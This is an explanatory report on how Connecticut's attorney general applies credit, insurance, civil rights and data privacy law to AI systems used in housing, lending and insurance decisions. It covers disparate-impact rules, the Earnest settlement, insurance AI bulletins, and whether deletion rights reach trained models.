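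Mortgage lending has better data because lenders report the outcome of each application, along with the applicant's race and finances, under the federal Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Researchers know the 2023 denial rates from these reports. No comparable public record exists for rental or job applications, and landlords often don't record race. An investigator can estimate it from surnames and addresses, but errors in these estimates make a real gap harder to measure.

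To settle the argument, the state would need records from a random sample of landlords and employers, including those with no complaints against them. The records would have to show each applicant's score, the cutoff, the final decision and the best available information on race and sex. Researchers could then compare businesses that had drawn complaints with those that had not. If large disparities without a good justification were just as common where nobody had complained, victims would be failing to notice them, and Tong's powers would be reaching only a fraction of the cases. If the disparities turned up mostly where people had complained, existing law would be working better than its critics think. Tong probably could not subpoena a random sample, since he would have no reason to suspect most of the businesses in it. The legislature would have to require the records, or the businesses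 would have to volunteer them.

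## Credit and insurance decisions: which law applies and who enforces it

Mortgage data can show a racial gap in refusals, but whether the gap is unlawful depends on the statute. In April 2026, federal regulators adopted a rule that makes a case based on such a gap harder to win for most loans other than mortgages. Tong has less power over insurers than over lenders because the legislature gave the Insurance Commissioner most of the authority over insurers.

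### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The main federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), prohibits lenders from discriminating because of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It covers both business and consumer credit, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Connecticut's ban, section 46a-66 of the General Statutes, also protects veterans, victims of domestic violence and people with disabilities, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Discriminatory credit practices prohibited* (2026).

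ECOA also gives refused applicants a right to know why. A lender normally has 30 days to send a notice that either gives the specific reasons or explains how to request them. According to Sheppard, Tong points out in the memorandum that lenders owe these notices when they use algorithmic models. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, telling an applicant that she missed the qualifying score is not enough.

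Suppose a woman in New Haven applies for a car loan, and the lender's model scores her at 571, below the 600 needed for approval. The lender could truthfully write that the model scored her low, but she could not use that to find a mistake or improve her chances. To find the specific reasons for the denial, the lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, a method that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts.

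| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 168 | 196 | −28 |
| Debt compared with income | 122 | 131 | −9 |
| Time at current job | 96 | 93 | +3 |
| Length of credit history | 185 | 182 | +3 |
| Total | 571 | 602 | −31 |

The lender should therefore name her payment history first and her debts second. If she has never missed a payment, she now knows to look for someone else's debt in her credit file.

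The score in this example is the sum of the points for each factor. In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so a missed payment may count more against someone with a short credit history. The lender then needs a method for dividing the shortfall among the factors, and two reasonable methods can produce different main reasons.

### The federal rule on disparate impact

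The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. The rule removed the provisions of Regulation B that supported disparate-impact claims, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programs designed for disadvantaged groups, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons.

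The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never before taken the position that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and it told Congress so that spring.

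Supporters argue that the old approach went beyond the statute. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) criticizes disparate-impact theories "untethered to demonstrable causation" and welcomes a return to the text. Supporters do have a textual argument, because the Supreme Court relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable when it upheld disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015, and ECOA has no similar phrase. Opponents can cite congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed an "effects test" for credit, modeled on *Griggs*.

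Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But ECOA protects lenders that follow the bureau's rules in good faith, even if a court later finds a rule invalid. A borrower who persuades a judge that the bureau was wrong could therefore still recover nothing.

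Unless a court sets the Regulation B rule aside, whether an applicant can bring a federal disparate-impact claim in December 2026 depends on the type of loan. Mortgage applicants can still bring one under the Fair Housing Act, but applicants for car loans, credit cards, student loans and most business loans have to rely on state law. Lenders everywhere still face liability for disparate treatment, including the use of a proxy for race such as a zip code, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

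### How much Connecticut law can replace

The bureau cannot amend Connecticut's statute, but its rule may weaken the statute indirectly. Section 46a-66 prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic and does not mention effects. A state judge deciding whether the section covers disparate impact would probably look to federal law for guidance, and the federal regulation now favors lenders.

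Subsection (b) is a bigger problem for Tong. It protects a lender from liability under the section for anything done "in conformity with" a regulation of an agency that has authority under ECOA. The parallel ban on sexual orientation discrimination in lending names the bureau among those agencies. Under that ban, the protection survives even if the regulation is later repealed or a court finds it invalid, according to FindLaw's *Sexual orientation discrimination* (2025).

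A lender will argue that it conforms to Regulation B if it avoids disparate treatment, since that is all the regulation now forbids. Tong can answer that conforming to a regulation means doing what it requires or authorizes. Regulation B doesn't direct any lender to use a variable that disproportionately excludes Black applicants. Tong's reading seems better, because otherwise Connecticut's ban wouldn't apply to any practice that federal law doesn't address. But the provision exists to spare lenders from conflicting duties, so a judge could side with the lender.

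A borrower who is refused credit can bring a claim under section 46a-66 to the CHRO or directly to Superior Court, but not both (Counsel Stack's *Discriminatory credit practice* (2026)). The borrower must sue within one year of the violation, and total punitive damages are capped at $5,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, according to FindLaw's *Discriminatory credit practice*. That amount is small for a large lender, so its main risk is liability for borrowers' actual losses or a suit by the state.

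Tong can bring a pattern suit under section 3-129g, but he cannot subpoena a national bank before suing it. The US Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce state law but may not demand its records beforehand. That case concerned New York's inquiry into racial gaps in mortgage lending. Tong would therefore need enough evidence to file suit before he could see the bank's model.

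### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts has come closest to testing Tong's theory on a loan model in actual use. On July 10, 2025, Campbell's office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used algorithmic models to decide who qualified for loans and on what terms. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), one model included the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college.

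This variable can lead to different results for two applicants with the same income and payment record because of where they studied. The office alleged that the variable had a disparate impact on approvals and loan terms for one product, penalizing Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Its announcement included no figures for the size of the gap.

The office also accused Earnest of never testing its models for disparate impact and of training them on arbitrary decisions by staff. Some of the other allegations had little to do with AI, including that Earnest used a "Knockout Rule" to automatically deny applicants because of their immigration status and that its refusal notices gave inaccurate information. The case was based on the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act and ECOA, according to *Massachusetts Settles AI Bias Case with Student Loan Firm* (Today's General Counsel,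 2025).

Besides paying, Earnest agreed to stop using the default-rate variable and the immigration rule. It must set up a detailed governance structure for its models, keep written policies on responsible use of AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the agreement took the place of a court order. No judge therefore decided whether the theory was right.

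The Earnest settlement still supports Tong's memorandum much better than Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies does, because Earnest concerned decisions about individual people. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* treats it as an example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. But Campbell settled nine months before the federal bureau finished its rule, and Tong would face a harder case today.

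If Tong sued a lender like Earnest in Connecticut, the claim about inaccurate notices would be the easiest to win because it does not require proof of disparate impact. The immigration rule would be harder to challenge under section 46a-66, which lists national origin and ancestry but not immigration status. To challenge the default-rate variable, Tong would have to overcome subsection (b).

He could try to avoid that subsection by suing under CUTPA, much as Massachusetts used its consumer protection law. Connecticut courts have sometimes found a practice unfair under CUTPA because it goes against the policy of another statute, even if that statute doesn't expressly forbid it. But CUTPA exempts actions "otherwise permitted under law" as administered by a state or federal regulator. The lender would argue that Regulation B permits its model, and Tong would again have to respond that the regulation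 doesn't permit a practice merely by not forbidding it.

### When an insurer may treat people differently

Insurers have a defense that lenders and landlords lack, because their business depends on sorting people by risk. In insurance law, "unfair discrimination" in rates generally means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. If drivers with poor credit-based scores cost a car insurer an average of $1,200 a year in claims and drivers with good scores cost $800, charging the first group more is ordinary risk classification.

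If Black drivers have poor scores more often, they will pay more on average. They could ask, under a disparate-impact rule, whether the insurer could predict claims as well with less harm to them. Under the usual test for unfair rates, the difference in claim costs may be enough to justify the higher rates.

Insurers may not use some information even when it predicts claims. The Connecticut Unfair Insurance Practices Act (CUIPA) sets different rules for different characteristics, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 704*.

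| Characteristic | Rule under CUIPA |
|---|---|
| Physical disability, mental condition or intellectual disability | An insurer may refuse, limit or charge more for coverage if it has a sound actuarial basis or relevant claims experience |
| Blindness | It may not do so solely because of blindness, but may consider the underlying cause as it would for anyone else |
| Genetic information | Most health insurers may not refuse, limit or charge more for coverage because of it |
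| Being a victim of domestic violence | Most health insurers, and property and casualty insurers, may not refuse coverage or charge more because of it |

CUIPA's own list mentions race only in a provision on reimbursement for health services, but it incorporates several other insurance statutes. Separate laws on insurance rates prohibit some pricing based on protected characteristics.

Risk classification is a much weaker defense when an insurer handles a claim. If a policy covers damage from a burst pipe, its terms determine what the insurer owes, and the owner's risk category is no reason to pay less. CUIPA prohibits insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation "based upon all available information" and requires them to give a prompt and reasonable explanation of a denial. One wrongful refusal is not a violation, because the conduct must be frequent enough to indicate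 a general business practice. An insurer that denied every claim above a certain fraud score without anyone opening the file would probably meet that test.

### How Acordia limits CUTPA

The Insurance Commissioner, rather than Tong's office, usually enforces CUIPA, and can hold a hearing, order an insurer to stop a violation, and impose fines or restitution. Policyholders cannot sue under CUIPA, as Halloran Sage's *State v. Acordia* (2013) explains, so they usually claim that a violation of CUIPA also violated CUTPA. The attorney general can make the same claim, but the Connecticut Supreme Court has stopped him from using CUTPA much more broadly in insurance cases.

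The state learned this when it lost a case against Acordia, an insurance broker. Acordia had promised five insurers priority in return for an extra payment equal to 1% of the premiums it placed with them, and it did not tell its clients. The trial court found that Acordia had breached its duty of loyalty to its clients and had therefore violated CUTPA. But the state never proved that any employee had steered clients to those insurers or that anyone had paid more, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *State of Connecticut v. Acordia, Inc.*

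The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2013. It reasoned that CUIPA defines unfair insurance practices in a detailed list and that legislators had repeatedly added to it, which showed that they meant it to be comprehensive, so a judge could not add a breach of loyalty. The court held that an insurance practice can violate CUTPA only if it violates CUIPA or, "arguably", some other statute regulating a specific type of insurance conduct.

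In 2024 the court largely ruled out the possibility it had left open with "arguably". Emergency doctors claimed that Harvard Pilgrim had violated Connecticut's surprise billing law and thereby CUTPA. The court answered that CUIPA determines which insurance practices can violate CUTPA, and that it would need a clear statement from the legislature before adding a statute CUIPA doesn't mention (Bartiromo, Cowherd and Kurs, 2025, *Significant 2024 Connecticut Health Care Case Law*).

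CUIPA's list includes statutes on life insurance rates but not the main rating laws for car and home insurance. If an insurer's use of an AI pricing model broke only those car and home rating laws, Tong could not bring a CUTPA claim over the violation, and the commissioner would have to deal with it.

### The Insurance Department's AI bulletin

Two years before Tong's memorandum, the Connecticut Insurance Department issued a bulletin titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (February 26, 2024). In it, Commissioner Andrew Mais reminded insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law. Tong stated the same principle, but Mais added instructions for putting it into practice.

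The department expects every insurer licensed in Connecticut to have a written program for AI that affects consumers. Senior managers must be responsible for it and answer to the board. The program should cover testing for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, with stricter controls where the possible harm is greater. It should also include notice to consumers that the insurer uses AI. An insurer that buys a model should check the vendor and, where appropriate, obtain contract rights to audit it and require its cooperation with regulators. The insurer remains responsible for a model it buys, which addresses a problem in the CoreLogic case, where the landlord and the vendor each blamed the other.

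Insurers organized in Connecticut must also file a certification every year, starting in September 2024. The national model bulletin has no such requirement, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). The Connecticut Insurance Department's form, *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, lets an insurer certify that it uses no covered AI, that it has a program, that it is "currently establishing" one, or that it complies by other means.

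The certification is weak evidence of fairness. The insurer does not have to report its test results, or even certify that it has completed any tests. The form sets no deadline for completing a program, and insurers based in other states do not file the certification, although the rest of the bulletin applies to them. Mais also let insurers comply by methods other than those he described.

The department's power to examine insurers matters more than the form. The department can inspect an insurer's models, test results, vendor contracts and consumer outcomes as part of its regular monitoring, without waiting for a complaint. Tong cannot do this to a landlord or employer. It is harder to judge whether the department uses this power well, because the bulletin does not require it to publish its findings.

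### Whether Tong can act alone on insurance claims

Tong's memorandum lists "insurance claims" among the business uses of AI and includes insurance among the areas that civil rights law covers, Privacy World reports. His office has some basis for stopping an insurer's software from discriminating, but less than it has in housing, employment or credit.

An insurer would cite *Acordia*, which the state lost, and the 2024 ruling, which narrowed CUTPA further. It would also argue that the CHRO's list of discriminatory practices, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 814c*, includes the ban on credit discrimination but no insurance statute. If an insurance practice is unfair but not on CUIPA's list, the commissioner must hold a hearing before anyone can ask a court to stop it under that act. The attorney general then goes to court on the commissioner's behalf.

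Tong's best answer is that CUIPA covers claims handling more thoroughly than most subjects. Under *Acordia*, he can still bring a CUTPA suit when an insurer has violated CUIPA, and automated denials without a reasonable investigation could be violations. Such a suit might also cost the insurer more than a hearing before the commissioner, whose fines for knowing violations cannot exceed $250,000 in six months. CUTPA allows up to $5,000 for each willful violation with no overall limit, so the maximum for a thousand willful wrongful denials would be $5 million.

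The attorney general could also use section 3-129g, since *Acordia* was about CUTPA and did not interpret that section. If software delayed Black policyholders' claims more often, he could argue that the insurer had deprived them of legal rights, but he would have to identify a law that gives them those rights. Federal law bans intentional race discrimination in contracts, and some federal courts have applied the Fair Housing Act to home insurance. A disparate-impact claim over car or life insurance would have much less support. The insurer would argue that CUIPA creates duties for the commissioner to enforce, not rights for individuals.

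The memorandum is therefore reasonably accurate about unlawful claims handling, but it overstates Tong's power if read to cover every biased insurance model. He could probably sue alone over automated denials that break CUIPA's rules. He would need the commissioner for most disputes about car and home insurance prices, and perhaps a new statute to challenge an accurate pricing model that has a disparate impact. Even in a claims case, he would benefit from working with the department, which can examine the insurer's software before anyone has proof that it is unfair.

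## Privacy rights over personal data used in AI systems

A rejected applicant can use the CTDPA without first proving discrimination. The act lets residents see the personal data a business holds about them, correct it, delete it and opt out of some uses. In the memorandum, Tong applies these rights to AI systems. They mostly help people applying for housing, because the act exempts most of the businesses or data involved in decisions about jobs, credit and insurance.

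### Who has to comply

When the act took effect in July 2023, it covered businesses that handled the personal data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or of 25,000 if they earned over a quarter of their revenue from selling data. Few landlords are large enough to meet either threshold.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025) lowered the first threshold to 35,000, effective July 1, 2026, and removed the second. It also extended coverage to businesses of any size that offer personal data for sale or handle "sensitive data" for anything beyond completing a payment.

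Sensitive data already included information about race, religion, health, sexual orientation, immigration status and precise location. The amendments added several categories, including disability, transgender status and government identification numbers. The law therefore now appears to cover a landlord with ten apartments who collects applicants' Social Security numbers for background checks. No other state's privacy law extends to all handling of sensitive data, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026).

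The act broadly defines a significant decision as one that provides or denies housing, employment, insurance, lending, education or health care, among other things. However, its exemptions exclude much of what this definition would otherwise cover.

| Decision | What the act exempts | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Nonprofits and public bodies; use of consumer reports, as far as federal credit reporting law regulates it | Most for-profit landlords, for other data |
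| Employment | Data about job applicants and employees, used in that role | Very little in hiring |
| Credit | Most banks and credit unions; data under federal financial privacy law | Other lenders, for the little data outside that law |
| Insurance | Insurers, their affiliates and their agents | Almost nothing |

Until July 2026, the act exempted every financial institution covered by the federal privacy law. It now exempts banks and credit unions only if they engage solely in financial activities, are supervised by a banking regulator and have a program for complying with that regulator's data rules. Online lenders that are not banks have lost their general exemption. But the federal privacy law covers most of what a lender learns from a loan application, so the change does little for a borrower who is refused a loan.

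State Senator James Maroney, who wrote the failed Senate Bill 2, has complained that too many residents' requests fall under an exemption (Connecticut Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act*, 2026).

### What changed for a person refused an apartment

The act defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability or economic situation. A tenant-screening score fits that definition. The 2025 amendments gave several new rights to the woman in Hartford whose score counted an eviction case she had won.

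| Her question | Before July 1, 2026 | Since July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can she opt out of profiling? | Only for solely automated decisions | For any automated decision |
| Can she see what the landlord inferred about her? | The act did not specify | Yes, except for trade secrets |
| Can she question the result and learn the reason? | No | Yes, if feasible |
| Can she correct wrong data? | Yes | Yes |
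| Can she have the decision reevaluated? | No | Yes, if feasible, using the corrected data |
| Can she find out who bought her data? | Only the categories of recipients | A list of the buyers |

Legislators closed an easy loophole in the opt-out when they removed the word "solely". Previously, a landlord could have had a leasing agent approve each recommendation and said that a person made the decision. A landlord might still argue that a decision involving a person is not "automated", but legislators would have had little reason to delete the word if they agreed.

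The act forbids denying goods or services to people because they used their rights, so a landlord who automatically rejected everyone who opted out would probably break the law. The act does not specify how a landlord must assess someone who opts out.

The bigger problem for the Hartford woman is the exemption for consumer reports. It covers a landlord's use of a report, but only to the extent that federal credit reporting law regulates and authorizes that use. Her landlord would say that federal law authorizes landlords to screen tenants with such reports, so the whole decision is exempt. She could reply that federal law governs when a landlord may get a report and what notice the landlord must give after a refusal, but not how the landlord uses a score to decide.

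The landlord seems to have the better argument when it only applies a cutoff to a screening company's score. If so, the right to a new decision does not cover one of the most common forms of automated tenant screening. The applicant could still dispute the error with the screening company under federal law, but that would correct her file without making the landlord reconsider. The exemption would not protect a landlord that ran its own software on application forms and past rent payments.

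Her eviction case is also a court record, and the act does not treat "publicly available information" as personal data. The 2025 amendments widened that exclusion. Information previously had to lawfully come from government records and meet a second condition, but now either is enough, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025). The Connecticut Attorney General announced that Senate Bill 4 then narrowed the exclusion from October 1, 2026, and strengthened the right to delete profiles built from public information. She could also argue that a score is the vendor's own prediction, whatever records went into it.

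Even if she overcomes these objections, the apartment will probably be gone. A business has 45 days to answer a request and can take 45 more if the request is complex. If it refuses and she appeals, it has another 60 days to respond. She could therefore wait up to 150 days, plus the time she takes to appeal, before she receives instructions for complaining to the attorney general. The act does not require a landlord to hold the apartment in the meantime. The right is more useful to someone who expects to apply to the same large landlord again.

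### Notices, new purposes and consent

Tong reads the act as requiring businesses to disclose in their privacy notices that they put residents' data into AI models, according to Hunton's *Connecticut AG Clarifies AI Compliance Obligations Under CTDPA*. The act has always required these notices to state why a business processes personal data, and training a model is one such purpose.

Since July 2026, a notice must also state whether the business collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The act does not define the term, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law* (2025) advises companies to be cautious when deciding which systems it covers. A typical tenant-screening model predicts a number from a table of facts and produces no text, so it probably falls outside the term,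 and residents would have to rely on the general duty to state purposes. A chatbot company can comply with the new rule by stating that it trains large language models on personal data, without identifying the data or the model.

The act also limits how much data a business can collect and what it can do with the data later. When Tong wrote the memorandum, collection had to be "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for the disclosed purposes. The wording is now "reasonably necessary and proportionate". A business needs consent to use data for a significant new purpose, unless the new purpose is compatible with the old one or reasonably necessary to it.

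Suppose a property manager wants to use years of rent records, kept for billing, to train a model that predicts which applicants will pay late. The act requires the manager to consider what tenants expected when they paid, how closely the two purposes are related, how the new use would affect tenants, the manager's relationship with them, and safeguards such as removing names. A judge could reasonably decide either way, because both purposes concern unpaid rent, but few tenants would expect their payment records to help decide whether a stranger gets an apartment.

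If the new use is compatible, the manager doesn't need new consent, but it must notify tenants of a material change that affects data it already holds and let them withdraw consent. Oregon's guidance is stricter and would require new consent.

A business needs consent to process sensitive data, whether or not it uses AI. Orrick lists race, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, citizenship, children's data and precise location among the examples in Tong's memorandum. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. If a resident withdraws consent, the business must stop processing the data within 15 days.

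That rule could have made it harder to test for discrimination, since a landlord can't compare results by race without data on race. The amendments include an exception that lets a business use personal data to find or correct bias in automated decisions, though it doesn't require such testing. The business must have no other effective way to find or correct the bias, and it must protect the data, delete it afterward and keep it from third parties. An auditor working under the business's instructions does not count as a third party.

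### Assessments for risky profiling

A business must write a data protection assessment, weighing benefits against risks, before profiling that could foreseeably cause an unlawful disparate impact or financial injury. It must also write one for any use of sensitive data. Tong reminds AI users of this duty in the memorandum.

The 2025 amendments, enacted in a law whose title mentions neither AI nor privacy, added a separate impact assessment for profiling used in significant decisions. The assessment must describe the profiling's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risks and what the business did about them, and how the business monitors the system. This requirement is a narrower version of one in the failed Senate Bill 2.

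The new assessment is required only for processing "created or generated" on or after August 1, 2026. A landlord that has used the same tool since 2024 could argue that it doesn't have to do an assessment, while Tong could answer that each new score is new processing. The business must report any performance measures it uses, but it doesn't have to compare results by race or sex.

These assessments are confidential, so applicants can't read them, but Tong can demand one that is relevant to an investigation. That gives him an easy way to find out how a landlord's tool works, though he first needs a reason to investigate the landlord.

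The act has stricter rules for people under 18. According to Captain Compliance, the memorandum describes a ban, starting July 1, 2026, on profiling minors in automated decisions about housing, jobs, education, health care and similar matters, except where the profiling is strictly necessary to provide the service. Businesses also may not sell minors' data or use it for targeted advertising, even with consent. These rules will matter more for apps and online education than for apartment rentals, since minors seldom rent on their own.

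### Buying data to train or run a model

Tong also says a company that buys a dataset from a data broker must make sure the Connecticut residents in it received proper notice, Privacy World reports. The duty applies to developers, businesses that combine data from several sources, and businesses that use AI. According to Hunton, Tong considers the buyer's use of the data unlawful if the original collector did not disclose that use.

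The act gives buyers a defense against this claim. A business that receives personal data in compliance with the act is not liable for its supplier's violations, and a broker's failure to give notice looks like that kind of violation. Tong's best answer is that the buyer has duties of its own. It needs consent to use data for purposes incompatible with those disclosed to residents, and if nobody told residents about AI training, the buyer can't easily show that training was compatible. This argument works well against a buyer that never asked what residents had been told, but is much less convincing if the buyer checked and the broker lied.

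In an earlier case, a Connecticut resident who had recently finished chemotherapy received an advertisement for cremation services in the mail. The office sent the cremation company a notice of violation and traced the purchased data by questioning the analytics firm that had chosen the recipients and the broker that had supplied the data. It concluded that they had used only names, ages and zip codes, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). The cremation company still changed its privacy notice to disclose that it used data from marketing firms.

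### Whether deletion reaches a trained model

The hardest part of the memorandum to follow concerns data that a business has already used for training. Charfoos and Reed (2026), in *Old Dog, New Tricks*, report that businesses must be able to honor access, deletion and opt-out requests "even if the data has been incorporated into AI systems". Privacy World notes that deletion is difficult, but neither source describes any method that Tong requires.

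Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the records. The finished model can run without those records. If a company deletes a person's record from its database and training files, future models won't learn from it, but the current model doesn't change.

The surest way to remove the record's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. For a tenant-screening model built from a table of past tenants, this may take minutes or hours. For a large language model, it can take months and cost many millions of dollars, so a company could not do it after every request. Developers can instead train parts of a system on separate portions of the data and retrain only the affected part, which is cheaper but can make the system less accurate.

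Retraining a screening model would rarely help the person who asked for it. Suppose a vendor estimates a 20% risk from data on 200 past tenants with eviction cases, 40 of whom later missed rent. One tenant who always paid has her record deleted, and the vendor retrains the model on the other 199. The estimate becomes 40 out of 199, or 20.1%, so if she applies for another apartment, her estimated risk will be almost the same as before. Correcting the facts that the landlord enters about her would help her much more.

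Deletion matters more for a language model that has memorized someone's address or medical history and can repeat it. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In *MUSE* (2025), Shi and colleagues tested eight of these methods on models with seven billion parameters, using them to remove news articles and Harry Potter books. Most made the models less able to repeat the material or answer questions about it. But all except one left severe privacy leaks, meaning that an outsider could still find evidence of what was in the training data. The methods also tended to damage the models' other abilities and worked poorly when requests were repeated, which is a serious weakness for a company that receives deletion requests every week.

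Material a model was supposed to forget can also come back when a company compresses the model by storing its parameters less precisely, a common way to make it cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. Models treated with these methods retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter. The methods change the parameters only slightly, so rounding can undo the change.

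Lee and colleagues' *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a more promising result. Training a new model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning made the removed abilities much harder to recover. In tests on small language and arithmetic tasks, this worked about as well as retraining from scratch and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. That is still too much computing for individual requests, and the researchers removed whole skills, not facts about one person.

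Companies can also block a chatbot from mentioning a person. This filter may prevent most of the harm, but the information stays in the model, and a cleverly worded question might still extract it.

### What the statute and regulators require

The act gives residents a right to delete "personal data", which it defines as information linked or reasonably linkable to an identifiable person. If a model reliably produces a woman's medical history when someone enters her name, Tong has a strong argument that the company still holds her personal data. A screening model trained on thousands of tenants' records but with only a few dozen parameters may contain nothing linkable to any one tenant.

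Two other provisions favor developers. A company that got the data from someone other than the resident can comply with a deletion request by opting the resident out of nearly all further processing. Developers of language models collect much of their training data from websites and other third parties, so this option could cover many requests. The act also does not restrict the use of data for internal research to develop or improve products, and a developer could describe training that way. Tong can respond that selling access to a finished model is not internal. In its 2025 guidance on facial recognition, his office also took the position that limits on collection and purpose apply even when a business claims an exception.

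Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, but in different circumstances. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in a 2022 settlement to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition images and any models developed from them. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that European regulators could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model.

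All three American companies agreed to the terms, and each case concerned data the government said the company had misused on a large scale. None began with one person's request to remove one record from a lawfully trained model, and no court is known to have ordered such a removal over a company's objection. None of the 2025 settlements that Tong's office described requires a company to delete a model.

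Tong's claim is therefore convincing for records, training files, stored scores and models that can reproduce a person's information, but doubtful for a model that has only learned general patterns. If a company trained a model on sensitive data without consent, he would do better to seek destruction of the whole model, as the FTC did, than to rely on individual deletion requests.

### Security and breach notices

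Two older laws apply when an AI system leaks data. Connecticut's Safeguards Law requires anyone who holds other people's personal information to protect it from misuse. The breach notification law requires a business to notify affected residents and the attorney general within 60 days of discovering unauthorized access to certain information, including financial, health and biometric data, government identification numbers and account logins.

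Charfoos and Reed report that Tong's memorandum warns against "data leaks and errant outputs" from AI systems. If a landlord's chatbot showed one applicant another's Social Security number, the landlord might have to send a breach notice even though nobody had hacked the chatbot. Tong's office holds that the 60-day notice period starts when a company notices suspicious activity, not when it finishes investigating, so the company has little time to work out what a chatbot disclosed and to whom.

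The office actively enforces these laws. In November 2025, Omni Healthcare paid $105,000 after waiting more than 14 months to report a ransomware attack that exposed the information of 330 residents. That month, the education company Illuminate agreed to pay Connecticut, New York and California $5.1 million over a breach of student data. Connecticut received $150,000 of that amount. The office does not attribute either breach to AI.

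### How the attorney general has enforced the act

Residents can't sue under the Connecticut Data Privacy Act. A violation also counts as an unfair trade practice under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, but only the attorney general can bring that claim. Someone refused an apartment therefore relies on the landlord to honor their privacy rights and, if the landlord doesn't, on Attorney General Tong's office to enforce them.

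| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints under the CTDPA | "Steady volume", no figure | Almost 70 |
| Complaints about data breaches | Over 100 | Over 60 |
| Breach notices received | 1,900 | Over 1,830 |
| Warning letters about late breach notices | Dozens | 63 |
| Settlements under the CTDPA | None | 1, for $85,000 |

Twenty-two of the complaints under the act in 2025 involved businesses or data that might be exempt. Many were about websites that compile public records into profiles of individuals, which the office said were often inaccurate. It asked legislators to narrow the exclusion for public information, which they did in Senate Bill 4. It also asked them to end the general exemptions for nonprofits and healthcare providers covered by federal privacy law.

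The one settlement was with TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace. The office first wrote to the company on November 9, 2023, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025). The company's privacy notice was hard to read and left out important rights, and some tools for using those rights did not work. TicketNetwork had 60 days to fix the problems but took more than a year. Companies lost the guarantee of a period to correct violations on January 1, 2025, according to Mondaq's *No More Warnings Ignoring AG Costs $85000*, so they can no longer count on a warning.

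Much of the office's other work under the act concerned problems its staff could see from outside the companies. By the end of 2025 it had conducted five reviews of companies' privacy notices, and the first three led to more than two dozen notices of violation. It also looked for websites that made refusing tracking harder than accepting it, and joined California and Colorado in checking whether businesses honored automatic opt-out signals from web browsers.

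The office's work on AI mostly concerned chatbots and facial recognition. It was investigating a chatbot company it did not name over design features that allegedly harmed minors. It argued that existing privacy and consumer protection laws apply to chatbots but that the state also needed a separate chatbot law, which legislators passed in May 2026. After complaints that a Connecticut supermarket was using biometric software to catch shoplifters, the office advised retailers to track false matches and check whether they affected some groups more than others.

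The office's report for 2025 describes no case about profiling in a decision on housing, credit or insurance, which is not surprising because most of the profiling rights took effect only in July 2026. But a tenant score is much harder to inspect from outside than a privacy notice, and the privacy section of Tong's office has only nine people, who also review every breach notice. They could start by asking the state's largest landlords how many profiling requests they have received and how many decisions they changed as a result. The TicketNetwork settlement already requires that company to report on its data requests.

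## Deceptive AI claims and algorithmic pricing

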